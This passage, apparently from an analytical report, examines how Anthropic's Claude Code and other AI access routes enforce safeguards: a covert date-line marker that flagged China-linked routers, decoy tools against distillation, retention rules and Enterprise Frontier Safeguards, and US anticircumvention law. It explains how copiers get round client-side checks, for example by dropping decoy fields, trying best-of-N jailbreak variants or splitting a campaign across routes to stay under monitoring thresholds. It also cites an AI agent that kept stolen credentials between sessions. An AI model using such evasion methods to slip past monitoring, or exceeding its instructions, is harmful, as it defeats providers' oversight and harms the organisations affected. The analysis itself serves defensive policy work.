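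Anthropic fixed this by changing the client. Claude Code now keeps the block on classifier requests even if the user has turned it off, as long as the requests go directly to Anthropic and the user hasn't signed in with certain organisational credentials. The setting still removes the block from all requests sent through a gateway or third-party platform. These exceptions suggest that the API requires identification only on some routes and for some kinds of sign-in, probably including subscriptions, though Anthropic doesn't explain the rule.

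Anthropic's server enforces a real restriction when it refuses unidentified requests, but it is checking for a block that the client wrote. Unless the server also verifies the block in a way that other software cannot imitate, it establishes only that the sender knows what to include. The auto mode failures also show that when a provider starts requiring information that it previously only recorded, the first to notice can be users who followed its documentation. In this case, those users lost a feature that was meant to protect them.

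### A mark hidden in the date

On 2 April 2026, two days after readers discovered the leak, Anthropic released version 2.1.91 of Claude Code. This version added another way of recognising traffic, the covert marker that Anthropic removed in July, but the release notes did not mention it. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits the Reddit user LegitMichel777 with exposing the marker. The web developer Thereallo (2026) published a separate analysis on 30 June, after finding the code in an installed copy with Anthropic's digital signature.

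*Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (2026) reconstructs how the client put a marker in the line that gave the model today's date. If requests went directly to Anthropic, the client left the line unchanged. If the user had set a custom address, the client compared it with two hidden lists. The first had 147 entries, including Chinese technology companies, services that appeared to resell Claude, and the whole .cn domain. The second had 11 keywords, such as "deepseek" and "minimax". The client then chose one of four nearly identical apostrophes for the word "Today's", depending on which lists matched.

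The client also checked the computer's time zone and, if it was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. The apostrophe and the date format together gave eight combinations, or three bits of information, in a sentence that looked ordinary.

The client read only the custom address and the time zone, both of which the user controls. It did not look up the user's internet address or check for a virtual private network (VPN), a service that can hide a user's location. The client stored the lists in lightly scrambled form so that a simple text search would not find them. LegitMichel777 argued that a skilled attacker could easily avoid the check, which seems right. A copier who used an unlisted address and set their computer to another time zone would have produced the same date line as a direct customer.

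The mark did not necessarily reach Anthropic either. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting* relied on the program's code, captured no live traffic, and notes that forwarding depended on whoever ran the custom address. A reseller could read the mark or remove it, and a gateway could have sent the marked prompt to Amazon Bedrock instead of Anthropic.

Anthropic confirmed the marker within a day. Shihipar dated the experiment to March, although the first public version to contain the marker was the April release. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the removal on 1 July. Resale was a real problem. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026), in Ars Technica, cites a Washington Post finding that resellers offered subscriptions that can cost $100 a month for as little as $12. But by early July, according to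 Malwarebytes, Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the marker, so the public doesn't know how many requests it marked, whether it caught any resellers, or whether anyone lost an account because of it.

### Alibaba's ban

The Chinese technology company Alibaba reacted within days, banning staff from using Claude Code from 10 July. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, quotes an internal notice that cites "back-door risks" and lists Claude Code as high-risk software. Alibaba owns Shen's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, but Reuters also reported the ban, citing a person familiar with the order. The Reuters report, republished by AsiaOne as *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), adds that Alibaba told staff to use its own coding platform, Qoder.

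*Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a wider order that also required staff to remove Claude models from company computers. Claude's models run on remote servers, so this presumably refers to software that connects to them.

The code read two settings and changed some punctuation, so calling the marker a "back door" is an exaggeration if that means it gave Anthropic control of a computer. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting* calls it covert route fingerprinting rather than proven spyware, which seems fairer. Still, Claude Code can read files and run commands, and Anthropic had just shown that it would add an undisclosed check to a routine update, so a company could reasonably worry about what a later update might contain.

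Alibaba also had other reasons to ban the tool. In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on Claude. Anthropic already restricts access from China, and Belanger reports that an anonymous source told Reuters Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms. The marker gave Alibaba a public reason to stop using the tool, but the ban doesn't show how dangerous the marker was.

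### Developers behind company gateways

The marker was active only when someone set a custom address, which is also how companies connect Claude Code to their own gateways. Most of these companies would not have been marked. For example, a company in Berlin whose gateway had an ordinary address would have sent the normal apostrophe and date. But an employee on a business trip to Shanghai could have triggered the marker by updating the laptop's time zone, and so could a company whose gateway had a .cn address. Thereallo, quoted by Belanger, argued that the feature mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things".

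An example with invented figures shows why this matters even if the marker is usually right. Suppose 100,000 developers use custom addresses, and 500 of them work for resellers or copiers. The marker flags 80% of those 500, or 400 people, and 2% of the 99,500 honest developers, or 1,990 people. Only about one in six flagged developers is doing anything wrong. If somebody publishes the design, all but 25 of the 400 might change their settings, while the honest developers keep theirs because they have no reason to think the news concerns them. The proportion would then fall to about one in 80.

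The attribution block, a documented signal, also causes problems behind gateways, but Anthropic's guide explains them and how to avoid them. Before version 2.1.181, the block changed with every request, which could stop some gateways and cloud platforms from reusing cached work and so raise the customer's costs. A worse problem occurs when a gateway merges the block with the rest of the system prompt, because Anthropic's server then treats the whole merged text as attribution and discards it, including the instructions for the model. Administrators had no such guidance for the date marker, and no reason to suspect that a time zone might count against their company.

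Thereallo suggested that Anthropic could have used a documented field and announced it in the release notes. Copiers would have avoided a documented field sooner, so secrecy gave Anthropic perhaps three more months of information about people who hadn't examined the client. But it also made Anthropic's other statements about privacy harder to believe, and the skilled copiers Anthropic most wanted to catch were the people most likely to examine the client.

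A mistake can also affect people who didn't trigger the mark. If a provider suspends a company gateway's shared credential because of one developer's time zone, every developer who uses the gateway loses access.

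## One model reached by several routes

A customer can send the same request to Claude through Anthropic's API, a cloud company's service, an employer's gateway or a reseller. Different companies run the servers on these routes, so the checks can differ.

### Who runs each route

On its own API, Anthropic operates the servers, receives the traffic and decides what to block. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) does all three. According to AWS, Bedrock does not currently share customers' content with the companies that supply its models, so Anthropic cannot inspect a Bedrock request. Anthropic can still train the model to refuse some requests, and it can make safeguards a condition of supplying the model. AWS says that some model providers require it to carry out human review as one such condition.

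Claude Platform on AWS is sold through AWS, but Anthropic runs the service under the same retention policy as its own API. Two Amazon-branded products therefore fall on opposite sides of Anthropic's trust boundary. Google Cloud also sells both kinds, which Anthropic labels "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed".

A company gateway sits in front of one of these routes and serves the company's employees. A reseller's server does the same job for strangers who pay for access. The provider sees the reseller's accounts but may know nothing about the buyers.

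| Route | Who operates the model's servers | Who can read the traffic | Who can apply a check |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Storefront, such as Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, partly on terms set by Anthropic |
| Company gateway | Whoever operates the route behind it | The company and that operator | The company and that operator |
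| Reseller | Whoever operates the route behind it | The reseller and that operator | Both, but the reseller earns money by letting requests through |

### The cheapest route sets the protection

An adversary who can choose a route will tend to choose the cheapest. For each route *r*, let *a*ᵣ be the cost of getting access and *d*ᵣ the cost of defeating the checks there. The adversary's cost is the smallest total:

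*C* = min over all routes *r* of (*a*ᵣ + *d*ᵣ)

Suppose someone copying a model wants a million of its answers to use as training data. The access cost covers accounts and tokens, and the cost of defeating the checks covers replacement accounts, staff time and wasted requests. The figures below are invented.

| Route | Access | Defeating the checks | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Provider's own API | $50,000 | $70,000 | $120,000 |
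| Storefront | $50,000 | $70,000 | $120,000 |
| Cloud platform | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Company gateway | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Reseller | $15,000 | $65,000 | $80,000 |

The copier uses the cloud platform and pays $70,000. If the provider makes the checks on its own API and storefront twice as hard to defeat, the total on those routes rises to $190,000, but the copier still pays $70,000 and may not notice the change.

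If the cloud company instead raises the cost of defeating its checks to $70,000, its route costs $120,000, so the copier moves to the reseller and pays $80,000. The cloud route became $50,000 more expensive, but the copier's cost rose by only $10,000. Strengthening the cheapest route helps only until another route is cheaper, and strengthening any other route doesn't affect this copier. To make the copier pay $120,000, somebody would also have to add $40,000 to the reseller route and $30,000 to the gateway route, and the provider doesn't run either of those servers.

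How hard it is to get access depends on the adversary. An employee who already has a gateway credential needs very little effort, while someone who cannot open a cloud account may have only the provider's own API. Stronger checks on that API would stop the second person even if they did not stop the employee.

The formula also assumes that the adversary uses only one route. Suppose the checks on the provider's own API, the cloud platform and the gateway react only when one customer collects more than 400,000 answers. An adversary who collects a third of the million answers through each route stays below every threshold and pays only for access, about $53,000. That is less than the cheapest single route would cost, and it works as long as the operators don't compare records.

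The decoy tools in Claude Code had an extreme form of this weakness. The client requested them only on Anthropic's own service, so a copier who moved to Bedrock didn't have to do anything else to defeat them.

### Why requests differ by route

Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform have their own request formats. On Bedrock, for example, the list of optional capabilities goes in the request body, while on Anthropic's API it goes in a header. The model's name also takes a different form. Neither platform accepts everything that Anthropic's API does, so Claude Code sends them only the capabilities they support, as Anthropic explains in its gateway guide.

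A gateway that uses Anthropic's format receives the full set, even if it forwards the request to Bedrock. Bedrock may then return an error about a field it doesn't recognise. Anthropic leaves translation between the formats to the gateway's operator.

Claude Code also limits some diagnostics and default settings to direct connections to Anthropic, and which ones it limits varies by release. Some headers show whether a request belongs to the main conversation or a helper agent, how long the previous tools took to run, and which requests serve the same user prompt. Claude Code sends these headers by default only on direct connections, and omits them when the user has set a custom address because a proxy might reject requests with unfamiliar headers. Anthropic offers the headers for scheduling, caching and attribution, but they could presumably also help an investigator reconstruct a task. They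 are normally missing on Bedrock, so their absence there would not be suspicious.

Claude Code's web-fetching tool contacts Anthropic directly to check whether a domain is safe, even if the developer has sent everything else to a gateway. By contrast, auto mode can request its server-side classifier review on Bedrock, Google's platform and Foundry as well as on Anthropic's API. A safeguard in a request field can therefore work across platforms, but only where the operator supports it.

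A refusal trained into the model is present wherever the model runs, but the operator has to run a separate classifier alongside it. This matters for Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that they share the same underlying model, and that Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to offer it more widely. A cloud platform that sold Fable without those safeguards would in effect be selling Mythos.

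### A retention rule for every platform

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a requirement that did not depend on any field from the client. To use Mythos-class models, which include Fable, customers must let the operator keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The requirement applies on every platform that offers those models. It mainly affected organisations with zero data retention, under which the operator discards prompts and answers once it has returned a response. Anthropic already kept data from its consumer plans.

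Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. A classifier that examines each request separately may not flag most of them. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of tasks that look harmless individually.

The server enforces the rule. Anthropic's API looks up the retention setting of the organisation or workspace and returns an error if it doesn't meet the requirement. Bedrock also blocks requests that conflict with the customer's retention setting, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Both safeguards fail closed, and modifying the client doesn't bypass them. Customers can turn on retention in one workspace and keep the rest of the organisation under zero retention. On Foundry, this requires a separate subscription to Azure,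 Microsoft's cloud.

At first, the rule required Bedrock customers to choose a setting called "provider_data_share" before they could use the new models. This setting sent their data outside AWS's security boundary to Anthropic, and AWS listed no other permitted setting for Fable 5. The security research firm Securosis objected that this destroyed Bedrock's neutrality: "The broker is now a passthrough." Many customers had presumably chosen Bedrock because the model's developer would not see their data.

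The arrangement lasted three days before Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic cited a US government export control directive, not the privacy complaints, as the reason. InfoQ advised teams that had opted in to restore the zero-retention default, because the setting applied to the whole account.

AWS now calls the data-sharing setting "legacy" and says that choosing it no longer sends anything to the model provider. Where a provider requires human review, AWS staff do it inside AWS. Anthropic also says that retained data from Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform stays with the cloud company. This addresses Securosis's objection about neutrality, but it means Anthropic has to rely on AWS to find misuse on Bedrock.

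Regulated companies had further objections, which moving the data from Anthropic to AWS did not fully answer. A bank that lets another company store its sensitive data may have to notify its customers, revise contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Some firms also have to control exactly who reads legal material, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. Anthropic had limited human review to flagged content and a small group of approved reviewers, and had recorded every access in a tamper-proof log. These precautions were sensible, but an outsider could still read a client's privileged documents.

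Anthropic makes a stronger case for keeping data than for keeping it for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company argues for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that should be 30 days. An attacker who knows the retention period could space out a campaign so that the operator never holds all of it at once, though the slower attack may be worth less to the attacker.

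### Logs in the customer's own cloud

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, with helping to design it.

Under EFS, customers can store the logs in their own cloud account and control the encryption keys, access rules and audit records. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. If they find a worrying pattern, they alert the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the conversations. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, said of the arrangement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates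 the detection."

That description is accurate only on some routes. EFS had entered public beta by 25 November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists it as available to eligible organisations on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Foundry support was still "coming soon", and customers could store logs with Amazon or Google, but not yet with Microsoft.

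AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes customer-held keys and storage only as plans, so a Bedrock customer should check that they are available before relying on them. In the meantime, AWS gives customers eligible for EFS ordinary zero retention until 31 December 2026. Anthropic made a similar offer for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. By Anthropic's reasoning, monitoring of those customers has been weaker during this period because classifiers could examine their requests only one at a time. Anthropic evidently considered that an acceptable risk for a selected group of businesses.

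EFS resolves most of the privacy objection because the customer keeps the data and the people who investigate alerts already have permission to see it. The alerts contain no prompts or answers, according to Pogorelec, so a security team can send them to its usual monitoring software without copying sensitive text. However, the customer has to staff the alert queue and pay for storage, which is easier for a large bank than for a small law firm. The customer also has to trust the operator's assurance that only automated systems read the logs.

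EFS does not cover some features of Anthropic's API. The code execution tool can keep data for up to 30 days, and the server keeps uploaded files until they expire or somebody deletes them. Anthropic warns EFS customers not to rely on the API to block such features, so a request that uses one by mistake can still go through. Under Anthropic's separate arrangement for US health data, the API generally returns an error if a request uses a feature that isn't covered. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep flagged content for up to two years under its zero-retention arrangements. A cautious buyer would ask for a contract that states how this applies to EFS.

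For Anthropic, the larger drawback is that the alerts go to the customer. This works well when the customer needs protection, for example from a thief with a stolen credential, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. Pogorelec cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A company whose credential was used in that operation would want to know. But if the company itself were copying the model, it would learn from an alert only that the detection worked. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what its own enforcement staff would receive. Restricting EFS to eligible organisations reduces this risk, although it does so by selecting trustworthy customers in advance.

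The announcement also doesn't explain how anyone would connect activity across different clouds. Anthropic justifies retention by pointing to misuse spread over several accounts, but AWS and Google hold the data from their own routes. If the companies don't share signals, an adversary can still split a campaign across routes, as the copier did in the invented example. A common retention rule makes the routes more alike, but it doesn't let any one operator see activity on all of them.

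### How OpenAI and Google divide the work

OpenAI announced its own approach to the retention problem two weeks before EFS. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which it would store the content, encrypted with the customer's keys. It objected that mandatory retention by the provider conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve.

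The design resembles EFS but differs in who receives a warning. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets a limited signal with the category and severity of the activity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account, even though its staff cannot read the conversation. This makes the system more useful when the customer is misusing the model. It also makes mistakes harder to resolve, because OpenAI cannot check the content behind a false alarm unless the customer shares it.

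The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic has narrowed since Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented them as opposites. Anthropic now has EFS, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers on particular models after written notice. In one version of this withdrawal, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. In another, used only to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged.

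These documents concern OpenAI's own API. AWS's rule against sharing content with model providers covers every model it runs on Bedrock, so OpenAI would depend on AWS's monitoring there, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's August announcement does not explain how Private Safety Processing would work on another company's cloud, whereas Anthropic named its cloud partners when it announced EFS.

Google sells Gemini mainly through its own services, so it is usually both the developer that designs the safeguards and the operator that receives the traffic. This avoids most of the problem of divided responsibility. Google faces that problem most clearly when it hosts Claude, where it runs the safeguards on one version and Anthropic runs them on the other.

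### When the user runs everything

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets people download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are examples. A user with suitable hardware can then run the model without contacting the developer. That user controls the server, the logs and any classifiers. The developer has no account to suspend and cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

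Training the model to refuse harmful requests still offers some protection, but a skilled user can weaken those refusals by training the model further. A cloud company that hosts the model can add its own checks, but a customer can avoid them by running the same weights elsewhere. In the formula, the access cost becomes mostly the cost of hardware, and the cost of defeating the checks becomes the cost of the extra training.

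This also affects what safeguards on closed models can achieve. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a criminal can rent hardware for an open-weight model for $30,000 and remove its refusals for another $5,000. If that model is good enough for the crime, no safeguard on a closed model can make the crime cost more than $35,000. If only the closed model is good enough, the criminal can't use the open-weight one instead, and the closed model's safeguards keep their full value. The same is true for a copier who specifically wants Claude's answers, since an open-weight model can't supply them unless somebody has already copied Claude.

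## What a bypassable control still achieves

A copier who had read Claude Code's source could probably avoid every client-side control described so far. But most people never read it, and even a copier needs time to discover that a control exists. A weak control can delay misuse and make casual misuse more trouble than it is worth. It may also give investigators evidence and help a provider in court.

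### How long a secret method pays

A simple model of delay is:

*B* = *hT* − *C*

Here *B* is the benefit, *h* is the harm the control prevents each day, *T* is the number of days until adversaries know how to bypass it, and *C* is the total burden on honest users, including those the control hinders or flags by mistake.

Suppose a control prevents $20,000 worth of copying a day and costs honest users $5,000 each day it is on. These figures are invented.

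| Method known after | Control switched off after | Harm prevented | Cost to honest users | Benefit |
| -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 90 days | 90 days | $1,800,000 | $450,000 | $1,350,000 |
| 90 days | 365 days | $1,800,000 | $1,825,000 | −$25,000 |
| 10 days | 10 days | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 10 days | 365 days | $200,000 | $1,825,000 | −$1,625,000 |

In the second row, the provider gains $1.35 million in the first 90 days and then loses all of it, because the control keeps hindering honest users after it stops hindering copiers. A provider that relies on a secret method therefore needs a plan for withdrawing it. Anthropic removed the covert date marker about 90 days after its release and within about a day of its exposure.

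Exposure can also have its own cost. If customers who felt deceived withdrew $300,000 of business, the $150,000 gain in the third row would become a $150,000 loss.

The provider usually doesn't know *T*, because it can see a blog post about its control but not a copier who has worked out the method and kept quiet. Copiers who recorded complete requests may have noticed the decoy field before the March leak. If so, *T* had already ended for the people Anthropic most wanted to stop.

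A bypass does much more harm if it is published than if one copier keeps it private. Suppose the control's benefit of $20,000 a day comes from 500 copiers at $40 each. A copier who avoids the control and tells nobody reduces that benefit by $40 a day. If that copier posts the method online, the other 499 can use it without having to work it out themselves, and the whole $20,000 is at risk.

A leaked key is easier to recover from than a leaked method. The provider can replace the key, and the check then works as before, but it can't make people forget a method. Anthropic can rewrite its code, but Kim wrote that the strategic surprise "can't be un-leaked", referring to the plans and defences exposed in March.

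Delaying a bypass is more useful when something useful happens in the meantime. Protecting a new model for three months may matter a good deal to its developer if a better model replaces it soon afterwards. A filter against dangerous requests that holds for three months only postpones the harm, unless the provider uses that time to build a server-side check.

### People who won't take the trouble

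Kim estimates that avoiding the decoys takes an hour of reading source code, which is enough to put off many people. A subscriber hoping to save a few dollars might give up. The hour of work would not deter the three Chinese labs that Anthropic accused in February 2026 of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, because an organisation that can run that many accounts can spare a programmer for an hour.

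The effect on casual users can also disappear quickly, because only one person has to work out the bypass. OpenCode's developers found out which headers made its requests look like Claude Code's, so its users only had to install the program. If 10,000 people would each have needed an hour to bypass a control, the total would have been 10,000 hours of work. Once somebody puts the workaround into a popular tool, the total falls to one hour plus some maintenance. Weak controls against casual misuse therefore last longest where nobody has much reason to build such a tool.

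Google's dispute with companies that collect its search results better illustrates the effect of raising costs through a server-side control. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that Google stopped letting tools request 100 results at once in September 2025, so they needed ten requests instead of one. The marketing software company Semrush confirmed that a full analysis cost ten times as much. Another company, DataForSEO, found a workaround that cut costs by 80%, but Google blocked it within five days. Google could respond that fast because it didn't have to wait for anyone to update a client. Legitimate marketing tools also paid the higher cost, which should be included in *C*.

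### Deception as one layer

Decoys have a respectable precedent in guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, by Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, includes deception in its advice on building systems that can withstand attacks and recover from them. The announcement *NIST Revises Guidance for Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* describes an approach that limits the damage attackers can do, partly by increasing their "work factor", the effort an attack requires.

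*Deception Plays A Large Role in NIST SP 800-160* lists the guidance's four deception techniques. Obfuscation hides information, disinformation supplies false information, misdirection draws attackers to a place the defender has prepared, and tainting plants something hidden in a resource, such as a marker that shows where stolen data went. Decoy tools are mainly disinformation, though an unusual decoy could also serve as a marker. NIST's control on misleading information, reproduced in *SC-30 Concealment and Misdirection*, is intended to confuse attackers about a system's defences so that they may choose techniques that don't work.

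NIST also names five effects a defence can have on an adversary: redirect, preclude, impede, limit and expose. The blog Cybersecurity Science (2023) recommends these terms for making comparable and testable claims about a defence. "Preclude" would overstate what decoys do, since a copier can avoid them. "Impede" is plausible, but a provider making that claim should be able to show how much extra time or data a copier needs. Anthropic's public accounts of its defences give no such figure for decoys.

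Copiers who know about decoys may need little extra work to filter them out. Suppose a copier records a million tool calls, and 50,000 of them are to invented tools. If the copier trains on everything, 5% of the examples are false. If the copier first compares each call with the list of genuine tools and catches 98% of the decoys, 1,000 remain among 951,000 calls, or about 0.1%. A provider could make decoys harder to filter by inserting subtly wrong calls to genuine tools, but an honest customer's software would then carry out those calls.

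Deception can also expose an adversary, and it can keep doing so after its design is published if the design includes a secret that the defender can replace. Reddit, for example, suspected that the AI search company Perplexity was obtaining Reddit posts through Google's search results. According to Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026), Reddit says that it planted a post that only Google's crawler could see, and that the post appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

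Reddit could describe this test in a public complaint and still repeat it, because only the particular post was secret and Reddit can always write another. A provider could similarly give each account different invented tool names. If one of those names later appeared in a competitor's model, it would point to the account that supplied the recording. Using one of two versions of a decoy in each of 15 places would give 32,768 combinations, enough to distinguish 24,000 accounts. A careful copier could compare recordings from several accounts and discard whatever differed, but that is more work than deleting one request field.

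Avoiding a control can itself be evidence if honest users seldom avoid it. A missing decoy field is weak evidence because the field can disappear by accident. A forged client fingerprint is less likely to be accidental, but an investigator still has to find out who was running the software and why.

### What US law counts as an access control

Section 1201 of US copyright law, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), prohibits circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits supplying tools made for that purpose. A provider might hope this gives legal force to a technically weak check.

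According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a measure "effectively" controls access to a work if, in its ordinary operation, people must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. Circumvention includes decrypting a work, or acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a measure, without that authority. An unreliable control can therefore qualify, even after somebody has bypassed it. If only unbreakable controls qualified, the ban on circumvention would apply only to controls that nobody could circumvent.

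There must still be some barrier, though. The printer company Lexmark used an authentication check between its printers and toner cartridges, and sued Static Control, which made chips for rival cartridges. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled for Static Control. Stanford CIS (2004) quotes the court's finding that a printer's owner could read Lexmark's program from memory "with or without the benefit of the authentication sequence". The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Static Control, says the problem was that the same software had other "open interfaces". A provider that checks one route to a model and leaves another open could face a similar argument.

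Website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to leave certain pages alone, but the file does not block them. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by ignoring these instructions. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the claim in December 2025. *U.S. Courts Step-In to Rule on Digital Copyright* (law.co.il, 2025) reports that he compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". Ziff Davis then proposed adding allegations about industry practice and changes to OpenAI's crawler, but Stein refused permission in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

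Two rulings in July 2026 concerned a stronger control, Google's SearchGuard. It sends a small program to the visitor's browser, and Google's server refuses access unless the browser returns the right answer. SerpApi, which sells search results to other companies, allegedly disguised its automated queries as human ones and reused correct answers in browsers that hadn't produced them.

On 20 July, a federal court in California dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi. According to PPC Land, the judge accepted that Google had adequately alleged circumvention. Google lost because many search results contain no copyrighted material, and because it had not shown that the owners of copyrighted images in other results had authorised SearchGuard. Google filed a narrower complaint and lost again in November. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search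 Scraping*, notes that the judge did not declare SerpApi's practices lawful, and that Google had until 30 November to amend its complaint again.

On 31 July, a federal court in New York let Reddit's main claims against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed over the same control, SearchGuard. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the defendants argued SearchGuard could not control access to pages that any human could read. The court disagreed, comparing it to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for others. Reddit also described its licensing agreement with Google in detail, including Google's duty to guard against unauthorised access. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* suggests that companies which document such permissions clearly will have stronger claims. Reddit still has to prove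 its allegations, since the court was ruling only on a motion to dismiss.

None of these cases concerned distillation, but they suggest how a court might treat the controls in Claude Code. The decoy field probably would not qualify as an access control, because a client that leaves it out still receives an answer. The client hash would have a stronger claim than the decoy field if Anthropic's server refused every request without a valid hash. Relying on code that runs on the user's machine would not necessarily disqualify it, since SearchGuard does the same.

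Anthropic would then have to identify a copyrighted work that the control protects. US copyright requires a human author, and answers written by a model may not have one. In *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, Johnson (2026) calls questions about data ownership in AI systems "fraught". Google's first defeat shows how much this can matter.

The law also fits poorly because a copier with a paid account is usually allowed to read the answers, while the provider objects to training on them. In the Reddit case, the court dismissed a separate claim under section 1201(b), which covers tools for defeating controls on copying and other uses of a work, because SearchGuard controls only access. A provider whose safeguard controls neither access nor use gets little help from either part of the law.

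Keeping a control secret may create legal problems for the provider. Section 1201 lets people disable a measure's undisclosed collection of personally identifying information about their online activities, if they had no other way to prevent it and gain no other access by doing so. A time zone and a gateway address probably wouldn't count as personally identifying, but a provider that had documented the control wouldn't need to argue the point. The law also permits some reverse engineering to make independently written programs work together, although that wouldn't entitle their users to a subscription on terms the provider had refused.

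### Promises that customers make

Contract law avoids several of these difficulties. A customer who promises not to use Claude to build a competing model breaks that promise by doing so, even if no technical control is in place and no one owns copyright in the answers.

OpenCode is the best evidence for Kim's view that the real protection is legal. Anthropic's technical block in January 2026 did not end the project's built-in Claude sign-in, but legal threats in March did. OpenCode had a public product and a known creator, so Anthropic knew whom to threaten and OpenCode had something to lose.

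A bypassable control can support a contract claim, because a customer who removes a documented check has trouble claiming not to have known about the restriction. Keeping the check secret increases delay by making *T* longer, but it gives customers no such notice. Anthropic's date marker was secret, so it could help to find resellers but could not warn them.

Goldman notes in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the Supreme Court has suggested unauthorised access under US computer-crime law may depend on whether a technical "gate" is up or down. Goldman thinks the Ziff Davis ruling casts some doubt on treating robots.txt as a gate. A provider that lets every request through and only records missing fields would have trouble showing that its gate was down for a particular customer.

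Contracts work poorly against the organisations most likely to copy a model on a large scale. Anthropic says the three labs it accused broke its terms and regional restrictions through false accounts and commercial resellers. A lab that buys from a reseller may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. Even if Anthropic proved who was responsible and won in a US court, it could struggle to collect damages from a company whose staff and assets were in China. A claim under section 1201 would face the same problem. Closing accounts is easier, though a reseller can open new ones.

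### What Congress has proposed

Several bills would let the US government act against foreign copiers without waiting for a provider to sue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) covers only American-owned, closed-source models. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, it would require an assessment of attacks and a public list of the attackers. It would also authorise sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts foreign organisations' access to US technology. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, a week after its introduction.

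Four senators from both parties introduced a similar bill, the BLADE Act, on 5 August (Senator Bill Hagerty's office, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). Another bipartisan proposal would have NIST develop guidance on countering such attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, October 2026). Congress had not passed the House bill by mid-November, when Hansen urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

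Sanctions could reach companies that a contract claim cannot. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that cloud providers, chip distributors and equipment suppliers also see an Entity List designation as a warning that dealing with the listed company is risky. The Center for Data Innovation is more doubtful, because a lab with its government's backing might accept the restrictions as part of doing business. It also criticises existing law for giving the government and targeted AI companies no systematic way to share intelligence.

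A weak control would help with these measures by producing evidence. An official deciding whether to list a company needs to know who was behind the accounts, and a bypassed request field would supply only a small part of that information. For some of the campaigns it described in February, Anthropic also used what other companies had seen on their own platforms.

### Robustness under the EU code

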